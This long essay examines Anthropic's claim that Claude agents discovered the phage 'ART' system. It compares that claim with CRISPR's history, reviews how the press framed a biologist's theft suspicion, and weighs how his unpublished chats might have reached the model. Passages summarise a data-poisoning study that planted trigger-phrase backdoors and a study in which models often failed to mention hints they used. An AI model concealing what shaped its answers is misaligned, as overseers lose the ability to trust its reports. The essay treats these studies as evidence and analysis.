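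DRT3 is an even stranger system, made up of two reverse transcriptases and a non-coding RNA. Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, credits the work on it to Alex Gao's team at Stanford. IFLScience explains that one enzyme copies a short stretch of the RNA in the ordinary way, while the other uses some of its own amino acids as the template instead of RNA. The researchers worked this out from detailed images of the assembled complex.

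Nobody could have guessed this from the order of the genes. On a map of the genome, DRT3 appears as two known kinds of enzyme beside an RNA, an arrangement no odder than ART's and arguably less odd. Everything that made DRT3 famous came from later work. ART might turn out to do something equally odd or something quite dull, and its layout gives little indication of which.

Biologists expect fairly standard evidence. Altae-Tran, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the functional diversity of rare CRISPR-Cas systems with deep terascale clustering*, put one newly found system into the laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, along with an array they had rewritten to match DNA they had chosen. The bacteria then took up that DNA about a thousand times less often. The effect vanished when the team removed any one of the system's five proteins, or changed a few amino acids in the protein that does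 the cutting. They also purified the parts and observed them cutting DNA in a test tube.

Rewriting the array showed that the RNA sets the target, and removing the neighbouring genes showed that they are parts of one system. Anthropic has no equivalent evidence for ART. Its laboratory showed only that the array produces short RNAs. An obvious next experiment would be to delete the array from a phage and see whether the phage still infects bacteria as well as before. Even that could show only that the array matters to the phage, and working out why would take longer.

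### CRISPR as a test case

Anthropic addresses this objection in its announcement, writing that many revolutionary discoveries "started with a scientist noticing something odd" and giving restriction enzymes, CRISPR and Taq polymerase as examples. Taq polymerase is a DNA-copying enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium. It works at high temperatures and became the basis of PCR, the standard laboratory method of copying DNA.

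CRISPR is the only one of these examples that began, like ART, as a pattern in DNA with no known purpose. The other two began with something a protein or a cell did. The researchers who isolated Taq polymerase already knew that it copied DNA, and the search for restriction enzymes began after biologists noticed that some bacteria resisted phages grown in other strains.

The history of CRISPR took 25 years and involved many people:

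| Date | What biologists established | Who usually gets the credit | Nearest equivalent for ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *E. coli* has a row of evenly spaced repeats | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues | An agent sees the array |
| 1993–2002 | Many microbes have such repeats, often with the same genes nearby | Francisco Mojica, Ruud Jansen and others | The array, enzyme and partner gene recur together |
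| 2005 | Stretches between the repeats match viruses, which suggests immunity | Mojica and two French groups | None yet |
| 2007 | Adding a matching stretch makes a bacterium resist a phage | Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues | None yet |
| 2012 | An RNA can direct the enzyme Cas9 to cut DNA that a researcher chooses | Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, with related work by Virginijus Šikšnys | None yet |

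Ishino's team in Osaka came across the repeats while sequencing a nearby gene, and wrote that "the biological significance of these sequences is not known". Anthropic could say the same of ART today. Mojica, at the University of Alicante in Spain, saw similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and searched for them in others. By 2000 he had found them in about 20 species and recognised them as one family. In 2002 Jansen and colleagues in the Netherlands introduced the name CRISPR and described the genes that accompany the repeats.

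ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in 2002. It has a recurring layout with named parts, and its array is known to produce small RNAs, as researchers reported that year for CRISPR-type repeats in one microbe. ART is well past the stage CRISPR had reached in 1987, but no one yet has a good idea of what it is for.

Mojica got that idea at a computer, by comparing the stretches between the repeats with sequences in public databases. Some of them matched phages, and bacteria carrying a match tended to resist that phage, so he proposed that the array was a record of past infections. Several journals rejected the paper before one published it in 2005. Two years later, Barrangou, Horvath and colleagues at the food company Danisco proved the point by showing that adding stretches made bacteria resistant and removing them took the resistance away.

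This complicates Harrington's argument a little. The most important clue to what CRISPR does came from matching patterns in DNA, which is the kind of work Claude did for ART. An agent could run the same comparison on the variable parts of ART's array in minutes. Anthropic still lists the RNAs' targets as unknown, so presumably nobody has found an equally revealing match. If Claude had found one, the claim to a discovery would be much stronger, even before any experiment.

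### Who was rewarded for CRISPR

The largest reward, the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Doudna and Charpentier for the last step in the table. Nover's *CRISPR gets an AI upgrade* describes it as a prize for the gene-editing method. Feng Zhang, whose favourable comment Anthropic quoted, is also well known, and MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* credits his team with adapting bacterial CRISPR systems into editing tools. Mojica did not share the Nobel, but he shared the Albany prize, a major American award in medicine, in 2017. Histories of the subject generally mention Ishino briefly at the start.

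Hardly anyone would deny that Ishino's team discovered the repeats, but people remember the team's 1987 observation because of what other scientists learned over the next quarter century. If the repeats had turned out to do nothing, the observation would be an obscure remark at the end of a paper about something else.

If ART follows the same course, most of the credit is still available, and either side could miss it. Anthropic has a laboratory and a large supply of agents, and Mestre's team knows the enzymes better than almost anyone. But the preprint is public, and a third group could use its sequences to work out the function first. Claude and Mestre would then both be in Ishino's position, regardless of which of them saw the array earlier.

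CRISPR is also unrepresentative, since Anthropic and its critics discuss it only because it became important. Most strange repeats in microbial DNA have never led to anything. Explaining ART may also take less time than explaining CRISPR did, because Mojica had few phage genomes to compare with his repeats, whereas biologists now have enormous databases. Sternberg's team explained its DRT within about four years of the family's identification. Someone could well find out what ART does by 2030 if it does anything interesting.

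### How common candidate systems are

Biologists find many systems of this sort, often in batches. The Innovative Genomics Institute, which Doudna founded, describes mining sequence databases as the typical way to look for new CRISPR systems. The 2023 survey by Altae-Tran and colleagues started with 8 billion proteins and 10.2 million CRISPR arrays. Software reduced these to about 130,000 protein clusters associated with CRISPR-like repeats. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and found 188 previously unreported systems.

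They described experiments on four of the 188, or about 2%. The other 184 were much like ART, sets of neighbouring genes and repeats that probably had some function. Some were arguably better understood than ART, because they belonged to a family whose general purpose was known. A specialist who has seen a list like this will not be very impressed by one more entry, which helps explain the irritation at Anthropic's announcement.

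Yet the same paper undermines the complaint about the word "discovery". According to its one-sentence summary, the team used its algorithm to "discover 188 previously unreported CRISPR-linked gene modules". Zhang was one of the senior authors, and the paper appeared in *Science*. If these biologists could discover 188 modules while testing only four, it is hard to see why ART must be tested before it counts as a discovery. Harrington could fairly answer that a specialist reading *Science* knows that "discover" need not mean that every module was tested, while a member of the public reading about a "novel enzyme system" on a company's website does not know how little testing the word implies.

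ART got far more attention than two other new systems in the news around the same time, though there was far less to report about it. The obvious reason is that an AI had found it. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, *An ancient viral system sheds light on the origins of CRISPR* (Delange, 2026) reported a viral system that targets genes and might be useful for editing. On 13 October, *Newly Discovered Antiviral System in Bacteria Is ‘Strangest of Its Kind’* (Stanley, 2026) described a bacterial defence that had already inspired a research tool called the Detectron. Both teams could say what their system did when they announced it.

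Faster searches will make this imbalance worse. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI can now generate hypotheses so quickly that science may suffer unless verification keeps up. Anthropic's agents produced about 20 reports in less than a day, but a laboratory might need months or years to test whether any one of them describes a working system. As candidates become more plentiful, the people who can test them become more valuable and each candidate is worth less.

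### The case for taking the find seriously anyway

Zhang's judgement is the best reason to think that ART is more than another entry on a list. He has seen many candidate systems, including the 188, so he is unlikely to call every one "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation, as he did ART. But a recommendation to investigate further is compatible with everything Harrington wrote, so the two disagree much less than the press coverage suggests.

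MIT Technology Review offered a different defence. According to *Media Monitor*, the magazine considered reducing 200,000 candidates to a short list proper science, and thought it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could do it. The 2023 survey supports this view, because it relied on human experts to turn software output into a list of 188, while Claude's agents did comparable sorting on their own. This is an advance in method even if none of the reports leads to a discovery.

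But the argument fits the search as a whole better than it fits ART, which one agent found by looking at the raw DNA, not through the sorting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". This describes the sorting fairly but seems to understate the work of the agent that found the array. That agent did roughly what Ishino's team did in 1987, and also checked whether the pattern was known.

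Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, took the same view in Smithsonian magazine, calling the work a major advancement whatever ART turns out to do, because the AI had made the find mostly on its own. Bassi sensibly separates the importance of the method from that of the enzyme. But the claim then depends on how independent Claude was, and the technical report shows that people directed part of the analysis.

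### "Breakthrough or bust"

MIT Technology Review mainly objected that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves, when they could present them as tools for scientists, like microscopes or supercomputers. Some scientists think this doesn't match how research works, since new knowledge more often comes from people collaborating with a growing set of tools. The magazine argued that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery reduces the debate to "breakthrough or bust".

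In September, Anthropic had a modest result in biology and a fairly impressive one in method, and for weeks people argued over whether it all was historic or worthless. The CRISPR timeline shows how poorly a yes-or-no question suits this kind of work. Mojica's 2000 finding was a useful step whose value became clear later, so it would be silly to ask whether it was a breakthrough or a bust.

The magazine compared ART with a claim from earlier that month, when OpenAI announced that a team of its agents had solved a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. *Scientific American* later asked whether it was the problem that really mattered, and a mathematician accused the models of using his work without credit. The two disputes sound alike, but the scientific result for ART is still unfinished, whereas a correct proof is complete and only its importance and the credit for it remain to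 be judged.

Some philosophers hold that a discoverer must have abilities such as competence or an awareness of its own thinking, so current AI systems can't qualify whatever they find. Duede and Friedman reject this in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* and tie discovery to success in dealing with gaps in knowledge. Their approach suits ART better because gaps come in different sizes. The question of which pieces of DNA belong together has been answered, but the much larger question of what they do is still open.

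Harrington proposed that AI companies set the bar high now, so that everyone appreciates the moment when an AI discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism. The magazine doubted that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman would want this while they are trying to outdo each other. A high bar would protect the public from inflated claims, but it would still allow only the same two answers, and "bust" would be the usual one. Most good biology done by humans would also fail to meet that standard.

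Making the claim more precise would have caused less trouble than setting a stricter standard for what counts as a discovery. Anthropic later added to its web page that the system's function is unknown, a description that Harrington, and probably Mestre, could accept.

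## How the press turned a question into a story of theft

While biologists argued over whether ART was a discovery, some newspapers began to present it as a theft. The basic facts hardly changed between late September and mid-October, but the headlines ranged from a question about the AI's independence to a "stolen scientific discovery". The strongest wording came last, eight days after CNN reported that Mestre was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work.

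### The headlines in order

The first exaggeration favoured Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Semana's *Dario Amodei dio anuncio que sorprende al mundo* (2026) told Colombian readers that Claude had found something that "would change" how people modify DNA. The Spanish conditional leaves a little room for doubt, but nobody has shown that ART can modify DNA.

Once Mestre had spoken to the New York Times, editors had a conflict to report, and some described it quite neutrally. In Argentina, Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions the dispute only in the summary below the headline, as a "controversy" with researchers who say they have studied the same structures since 2022. CNN also used the word "controversy". On the same day, a Scripps-owned television station in San Diego ran a story under the same byline, *Anthropic’s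 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

| Date | Outlet | Main wording of the headline, in English |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Semana | Claude found something that would change how people modify DNA |
| 27–28 September | New York Times, in The Irish Times' reprint | Did Anthropic's AI really make a discovery on its own? |
| 28 September | Anadolu Ajansı | Biologist who has worked on the system for four years suspects he trained the AI |
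| 29 September | Smithsonian magazine (Bassi) | Anthropic says its AI discovered a new enzyme system |
| 30 September | elDiario.es (Martínez Ron) | A Spanish biologist also suspects that AI has stolen his ideas |
| By 3 October | ThePrint | Did Claude make a discovery, or steal a biologist's work? (paraphrase) |
| 8 October | Perfil | Claude found a genetic structure of unknown function |
| 8 October | CNN and Scripps (Hunt) | "Claude-led" discovery is sparking controversy |
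| 16 October | Sabah | Claim of a "stolen scientific discovery" by AI: Mestre rises up against Anthropic! |

Perfil probably ran the most accurate of these headlines. It credited Claude with finding something, said that nobody knows what it does, and accused no one. Perfil filed the story under science, while elDiario.es filed its own under society, which may explain part of the difference in tone.

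The word "also" in the elDiario.es headline presumably refers to the mathematician who had accused OpenAI's models of using his work without credit. If so, Spanish readers met Mestre as the second in a series of victims, and the idea that AI steals research was already circulating before anyone had examined his case.

The AI is the thief in both the elDiario.es and Sabah headlines. This lets an editor print an accusation of theft without accusing any person, but it makes little sense as a description of what might have happened, because a model doesn't choose its own training data. If Mestre's drafts did end up in training, that was because of decisions or mistakes people made at Anthropic.

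Small edits also mattered in the milder coverage. CNN's headline was about Anthropic's *announcement* of a discovery, but the Scripps version dropped that word, so the discovery itself seemed to be causing the trouble. The summary on the Scripps page was more careful than most about credit, though, because it reported that Anthropic's laboratory "had used AI agents to discover" a pattern of DNA. That wording makes the laboratory the discoverer and the agents its tools, which is roughly how MIT Technology Review wanted AI companies to talk.

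### Which reports added anything new

The New York Times did the original reporting on Mestre's claim, interviewing Mestre and the bioengineer Seth Shipman and getting a reply from Anthropic. It questioned whether Claude had worked on its own, a question Anthropic had invited by stressing how little direction its scientists gave. Anthropic's announcement also described a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step", and the newspaper would have had much less to question if the company had led with that.

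Anadolu Ajansı's article of 28 September contains no new interview. It credits the New York Times, puts "suspects" in the headline and quotes Anthropic's denial at length, so it is a fair summary by the standards of agency copy. But it says Mestre's team had provided Anthropic with important findings about the enzyme, when the team had used Claude while working on those findings. Whether sharing a result with a chatbot amounts to handing it to the company is the question in dispute, and a Turkish reader could easily have taken it as settled.

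Two days later elDiario.es quoted Mestre on his decision to leave Claude, so it had apparently spoken to him. CNN then did the broadest reporting. It interviewed Mestre again, found outside scientists to assess the biology, and asked Anthropic for comment but got no reply. Anadolu then also interviewed Mestre, and Sabah printed the interview on 16 October.

At least four news organisations had therefore heard from Mestre by the middle of October. Their reports are more useful than copies of the New York Times story would have been, because he gave each of them slightly different details, but they all depend on him as the only witness. None of them is known to have obtained a dated draft or found a colleague in Copenhagen willing to confirm what the team had seen. Someone who saw the story in several newspapers might reasonably have thought the evidence was growing, when most of it came from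 Mestre.

Press coverage gave Anthropic's denial less prominence than the accusation. Neither elDiario.es nor Perfil included the denial in its headline or standfirst. Sabah also left it out of its account of the find and of Mestre's suspicion, where readers would most need it. The omission is strange because Sabah credits its text to Anadolu, which had quoted the denial 18 days earlier.

Some coverage left out Mestre's side instead. Two days after the New York Times report, Bassi's headline and standfirst in Smithsonian magazine still described an AI making a discovery "mostly on its own" and gave no hint that anyone disputed this. In the last days of September, readers' impressions of ART depended heavily on which article they read.

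### "Stolen", and what Mestre had said by then

When elDiario.es published its headline on 30 September, Mestre had raised the possibility that his information had been used in training. "Suspects" describes that fairly, but "stolen" is harder to justify because he was concerned about how a company handles data and had offered no evidence that anyone took anything.

Sabah had less excuse, because by 16 October CNN had published Mestre's more cautious position. Sabah's article also makes the claim stronger in the standfirst than in the text, and stronger still in the headline. In the text, Mestre says he can't be certain whether Claude drew on his unpublished research. In the standfirst, he has "implied" that Claude gained access to his data and copied his work, and in the headline this becomes a "stolen scientific discovery".

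The standfirst is right about Claude's access to unpublished material, since Mestre himself had connected Claude to his files, but the claim of copying is unsupported. For copying to have happened, the material would also have had to influence a different instance of Claude, run by Anthropic's biology group, and Mestre says he doesn't know whether it did.

The quotation marks around "stolen" in the headline suggest that someone had used the word. But in the text, it is the reporter who raises the idea of "theft", as a question about AI trained on human labour that the affair "brings to mind". Newspapers usually write the headlines for agency stories, though either the newspaper or the agency could have written this one.

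"Stolen" could mean several things here. Someone at Anthropic might have read Mestre's files and used them, which would be theft in the ordinary sense, but Mestre does not allege this. Automated training might have taken in his drafts despite the company's assurances, which would be a serious breach of trust that many scientists would loosely call stealing. Or Anthropic might simply have published first, in which case Mestre was unlucky and nobody did anything wrong. The headline fits all three about equally well, so readers learn very little from it about what Anthropic is supposed to have done.

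Sabah's standfirst also refers to a crisis over *telif*, or copyright, which seems to mistake what is at stake. Copyright could protect the wording of Mestre's dissertation, but not the fact that certain viruses have a repeat array beside a particular gene. Noticing ART early therefore couldn't give anyone copyright over it.

A humorous column came closer to the evidence than either theft headline. In *Claude descubre América*, published on 5 October in the Canary Islands edition of elDiario.es, Arozena (2026) joked that Silicon Valley has an admirable gift for discovering what already exists and charging a subscription for it. Arozena's other examples were Uber reinventing the taxi and Airbnb reinventing sleeping in somebody else's house.

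The joke is a bit unfair to Claude, because the array was unpublished, while everyone knew about taxis. But rediscovery is a more defensible charge than theft. Anthropic already concedes that Claude rediscovered the enzyme. If Mestre's account is right, Claude rediscovered the array too, regardless of how it found it.

### How far there was an "ethics crisis"

According to Martínez Ron's standfirst, the scientific community was "in shock" and calling for action. Sabah went further and wrote of "a major copyright and ethics crisis" in science, although the agency text underneath describes only a new ethical debate over whether the credit belongs to the AI tool or to human labour.

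The coverage names few scientists, and most of them were upset about something other than theft. Shipman and Harrington questioned whether ART was new or amounted to a discovery, and the outside scientists in CNN's report discussed how strong the results were and how much of the work Claude did. In their reported remarks, none of them accused Anthropic of using Mestre's data. Mestre is the person who has publicly raised that suspicion.

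Gene editing is a useful comparison because it went through an undoubted ethics crisis in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls before birth. Within about a day, more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed a statement condemning the experiment. By the end of the week, his university had opened an investigation and the organisers of an international summit on genome editing had called his work irresponsible. A court later sent him to prison.

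No university, scientific society or organised group of researchers appears to have issued a statement about the ART announcement. "Controversy", the word CNN and Perfil used, therefore describes what happened better than "ethics crisis", which is best read as a newspaper's phrase.

The lack of formal statements is only weak evidence about what scientists felt, however. Societies tend to move slowly, and they had good reason to wait while the central fact was unknown. A biologist who had spent two years pasting unpublished results into a chatbot might well have been alarmed by Mestre's story, but there would be no public record of this unless a reporter happened to call. A fair number of people may have been "in shock", but this is much less likely to be true of "the scientific community", which included people who thought the main problem was hype.

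### Who should have to prove what

The fear behind the theft headlines is reasonable, even though the headlines went too far. Unpublished results are most of what a doctoral student has to show for several years of work, and AI tools are now hard to avoid in a field that depends on code. Mestre's requests, which Anadolu reported, were mostly about consent and control. One was that companies disclose how long they keep researchers' data, since researchers can't judge the risk without knowing what a company still holds.

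There is a decent argument that Anthropic should bear the burden of proof. Mestre can show what he gave to Claude, but only the company can show what went into training the model. If Mestre had to prove his data was used, he would lose even if it was, because he has no access to the records that would settle it. By scientific custom, when an editor has serious doubts about a paper, the journal asks the authors for their original data rather than expecting the doubters to reconstruct it. Anthropic also chose to publicise the find and stood to gain from it.

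Claude has so many users that, in most specialised fields, some of them will be working on whatever the model finds next. If any resemblance were enough to make Anthropic open its records, nearly every result would bring claims, some from people who had only had a similar idea. It is also hard to prove that something did not influence a model.

A workable rule would probably require the researcher to show first, with dated documents, that the earlier work closely matches the announced result and that the model had access to it. The company would then have to answer with evidence an outsider could check. Mestre has described such a match but had not published the documents by mid-October, so Anthropic has some excuse for having offered only a denial. It might still be wise for Anthropic to offer more without waiting for him, because biologists who remember these headlines are likely to ask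 the same question about the next thing Claude finds.

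## Could Mestre's unpublished data have reached the model?

Mestre's unpublished data probably didn't reach the model, though Anthropic's denial rules out less than most news reports suggested. If the data did reach it, Anthropic could have trained the model on his chats, an employee could have read them, or an agent could have retrieved them during the search. Claude may instead have found the array from hints in published work or on its own, without using anything from his account.

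### What exactly Anthropic denied

Anthropic told the New York Times that it is "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system" and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". Bot Mutiny quotes both statements in the original English. Anadolu Ajansı also quotes Anthropic, in Turkish, as saying that its molecular biology team has no access to such records.

The remark about published work concerns priority, so only the other two remarks are relevant to Mestre's data. The phrase "any user transcripts" sounds broad and makes no exception for users who agreed to training. But Claude is a family of models dating back to 2023, and Anthropic's quoted statement does not name Mythos 5, the model that ran the search.

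The sentence can't be true of every model in the Claude family. Anthropic publishes a technical document called a system card with each major model. The cards for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and for Sonnet 4.5 that September, listed training sources that included data from users who had opted in.

So Anthropic must have meant something narrower. Since the question was about this search, the natural reading is that Mythos 5 saw no user chats at any stage of training. If that is right, Mestre's chats did not reach the model through training. But the company might have meant only that it used no chats when training the model in biology. Or "transcripts" might mean only the raw conversations, not text that an earlier model produced after learning from them. Anthropic could remove the doubt by naming the model and the stages of training its statement covers.

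The denial about staff is also narrow, because it covers only the "molecular biology team." Anthropic wrote in its announcement that a single team handles both Claude's training in biology and the laboratory experiments, but it isn't clear whether the "molecular biology team" includes the people who do the training. Those people are more likely to handle chats from users who allow training on them.

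### The rules on user chats, and Mestre's account

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* lists three exceptions: chats flagged for safety review, material users reported to the company (through its feedback buttons, for example), and chats from users who had opted in.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new consumer terms that let people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train new models on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw a notice with a prominent button for accepting the terms and, below it, a smaller training switch that was already turned on. Anyone who accepted without turning it off agreed to training. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days, as before, for everyone else.

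The permission covers new chats and any old ones that the user reopens. A 2024 conversation about the "jumbotrons" could have become eligible for training only if Mestre had continued it.

According to its help pages, Anthropic does not train on raw content that Claude reads through connectors such as Google Drive, unless that content ends up in the chat itself. So Mestre's connected Drive and Slack are less of a concern than what he typed or pasted. But in the interview that Sabah printed, he told the Turkish agency that he had also talked to Claude about unpublished work. Claude's replies are part of the chat too, so its summary of a connected file could be used for training.

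Business customers, including those using Claude for Work or Anthropic's programming interface, have separate commercial terms that bar Anthropic from training on their content unless they agree. Under another version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, an employer that provides an account is responsible for the data.

So it matters who provided Mestre's account. Recul calls it a "private Claude account", which suggests a personal one under the consumer terms, though "private" might only mean that nobody else could see it. No report names his plan or says whether he had left the training switch on. His complaint about vague default settings could mean that he found the switch on, or it could be a general point about the industry. His colleagues also used Claude, so their settings matter too.

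### How a model could absorb one team's result

If Mestre had a consumer account and allowed training, his chats had less than a year to get into the training data, unless he had opted in earlier. The team knew about the repeats by September 2025, about when the new terms came in, and Mythos 5 had finished its training before it ran the search in 2026.

If Mestre's chats about these enzymes were in the model's training data, they would have been a tiny part of it. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its training sets, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If the chats came to a million tokens, they would be one part in 15 million of a set that size.

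During training, a model predicts each next piece of a text. When a prediction is poor, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation a little more likely. An odd fact causes a relatively large adjustment because the model gave it a low probability. Training on a vast amount of other text then partly undoes that adjustment, so the model mostly loses a fact that appears only once but tends to retain one that recurs, especially in different words.

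The most dramatic examples of memorisation involve text with many copies online. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce most of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. An unpublished dissertation on phage enzymes lacks the many online copies that make memorisation easier.

Still, rarity offers less protection than the one-in-15-million figure suggests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much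 ordinary text as the smallest.

A doctoral student who pastes successive drafts into a chatbot for months could plausibly produce 250 overlapping passages. But companies usually remove near-duplicates before training. The planted documents also all taught one simple, artificial habit, which is easier to learn than which array belongs with which enzyme from scattered notes.

Training on a text can also change a model's tendencies even if the model can't recite the text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts with surprising contents and found that the models began to use the surprising words in unrelated contexts, sometimes after only three exposures. They inserted each text into small batches of training data, so it was far less diluted than a chat would be in the training of a large commercial model.

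If Mestre's chats did affect Mythos 5, they most likely made it slightly more inclined to look beside a jumbo-phage reverse transcriptase, or to treat repeats there as important. The model probably would not have recalled that a team in Copenhagen had found an array.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that there is a 50% chance that a relevant account allowed training, and a 20% chance that Anthropic's denial is wrong or doesn't fully cover Mythos 5. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the useful chats then got into the data in time, and a 20% chance that the model absorbed enough for them to make a difference. Multiplying these gives 1%, or 5% if the denial is given no weight. These are guesses, and the last one is the least certain, but it is hard to get a large result without assuming that models retain obscure material much better than the research suggests.

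### Staff, memory and retrieval

According to *Media Monitor*, Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Taken literally, that worry is about people reading his chats, which is different from the worry about training that he described to the *New York Times*.

Somebody with access to Mestre's chats would have had to open them, see that the array was important and tell the biology group. Safety reviewers are the obvious candidates, because Anthropic runs automatic filters for dangerous biology. Someone who regularly writes about viruses is more likely than most users to trigger one, even if the viruses infect only bacteria. Under the older privacy policy, the company could analyse flagged chats and use them to train models for its safety team, which is very different from passing research tips to a laboratory.

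A tip also seems unlikely to have changed much, and there is no positive evidence of one. By Anthropic's account, people asked the agents for unusual reverse transcriptases in general, and reverse transcriptases were an obvious choice without any inside information. Someone who knew about Mestre's work might have favoured ART when choosing among the agents' reports, but any molecular biologist would have noticed a report of a CRISPR-like array.

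Anthropic's agents are even less likely to have retrieved Mestre's data. Claude can remember a user's earlier conversations, but that memory is tied to the user's account. The agents would have needed access to Mestre's account or connected files, which would have been a serious security failure.

Another possible route is a publicly shared chat. Claude users can create public links to their chats, and in September 2025 Forbes found several hundred such chats in Google's search results. If someone in Copenhagen had shared a conversation containing the data this way, an agent with web access could in principle have found it while searching the literature. Nothing suggests that anyone on the team shared such a chat.

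The session transcripts record what each agent read, so they should show whether any agent retrieved Mestre's work. In a few minutes, Anthropic could search all 949 sessions for his name, "jumbotron" and any link to a shared chat. If the records are complete and the search finds nothing, the agents did not retrieve his work.

### Hints in published work

In February 2025 another biologist, José Penadés of Imperial College London, had an experience much like Mestre's. He studies small pieces of DNA that live in bacteria and exploit phages to spread. His team had spent years working out how one type got into so many bacterial species, when most phages can infect only a few. They found that these elements build their own shells and attach tails taken from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter.

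The team had not published its answer when Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days, the system returned the same answer as its top suggestion. Penadés was shocked and asked Google whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

*New Scientist* later reported a more ordinary explanation. The AI system's material included a 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe*, in which Penadés's team showed that these elements steal phage tails. The system still had to work out that taking tails from different phages would explain how the elements spread between species. Penadés said the pieces were already public and the system had put them together.

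This case makes Mestre's suspicion look less likely, since a striking match turned out not to require private data. But the comparison is limited, because Penadés gave the system a specific question and people could point to the paper that supplied much of the answer. No one has identified such a paper for ART.

Some published work comes fairly close to the ART finding. *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* (Wilkinson, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a bacterial defence in which a reverse transcriptase uses a neighbouring non-coding RNA to make "an array of tandem repeats" when a phage attacks. Training on this paper might make a model more likely to examine repeats near a reverse transcriptase. However, the paper doesn't reveal the ART finding, because its enzyme makes the repeats during the infection, whereas ART's repeats are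 already in the genome.

Biologists had also published the general strategy of looking for clues to a reverse transcriptase's function in the genes around it. Sharifi and Ye (2021), in *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes*, presented myRT, a tool that finds these enzymes and displays their neighbouring genes. They ran it on all complete and draft bacterial genomes and made the results available. ART is mainly in phages, so it may be rare or absent in that collection, but anyone who read the paper would have learned to check the neighbouring genes.

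Mestre contributed to this literature too. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes a large "Unknown Group" of bacterial reverse transcriptases. Biologists divide the group into three classes, partly by the protein domains that accompany the enzymes, and Mestre was the lead author of the 2022 paper that proposed those classes. Anthropic very probably trained Claude on the open scientific literature, so the model may have learned Mestre's approach to these enzymes from his published work without seeing any of his chats. Similarly, in Penadés's case, the crucial hint came from his own team's earlier paper.

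The most important public source is the DNA. Anthropic's scientists reused published RNA measurements from a *Staphylococcus* phage that carries ART, so the array in at least that phage was public. Mestre's team presumably also worked from public genomes. In that case, much of what the team kept private was an interpretation of public data. A published hint could have helped the agents reach the same interpretation sooner, but they didn't need one to reach it.

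### How likely Claude was to find it anyway

The easier ART was to find, the less its match with Mestre's finding should count, and a short calculation shows how much this matters.

This calculation starts from the 1% estimate for influence through training and assumes that a model under that influence would certainly have found the array. If the agents had a 25% chance of finding it without that influence, the fact that they found it multiplies the odds of influence by four, raising the probability from 1% to about 4%. If they had only a 1% chance, it multiplies the odds by a hundred, raising the probability to about 50%, and Mestre would have every reason to be suspicious.

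ART was probably fairly easy to find. Mestre's team had apparently seen the array, and Seth Shipman's remark may mean that others had too. Hundreds of agent sessions also examined reverse transcriptases and their surroundings.

On the other hand, the agents had less than a day, compared with years for specialists. The agent that found ART was also on a side path, so a second campaign might never have gone there. A 10% to 50% chance that a campaign would find ART independently seems reasonable. Combined with the 1% starting estimate, this gives a probability of about 2% to 9% that Mestre's chats influenced the find. Independent rediscovery, probably with some help from published work, is by far the best explanation.

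Mestre could reasonably start from a higher estimate, because he knows what he typed and how closely it resembles Anthropic's preprint. An unusual choice of examples or an error that appeared in both his chats and the agent's report would be much better evidence than the shared finding, because two teams that study the same phage will see the same array but are unlikely to make the same arbitrary mistake.

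### What the session transcripts can and can't rule out

An agent's remark that it could see the repeats "by eye" is good evidence that it found the array by reading the sequence. According to Recul, the agent also called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular". The array was in the sequence the agent was looking at, so the agent didn't need to remember that it existed.

But the transcript begins after training ended. If training on Mestre's chats had made the model more likely to focus on these enzymes, the transcript would still show an agent opening a stretch of DNA and calling it remarkable. The model would have no way to identify the source of that tendency.

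Models don't reliably report what influenced their answers, even when the influence is in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A faint effect of training would be much harder to report than a hint in the prompt.

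The part of the transcript before "by eye" is more revealing, because it may show why the agent opened this stretch of DNA. If the enzyme was unusually long, or the agent was working through a list, there is little reason to suspect that Mestre's data led it there. If it went straight to a jumbo phage without stating a reason, the suspicion would be a bit stronger. The other sessions provide a comparison. If the agents routinely looked at raw DNA beside hundreds of enzymes, one of them would have reached ART's array eventually. If they almost never did so elsewhere, the choice would need more explaining.

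### Tests that would settle it

| Test | Who could do it | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
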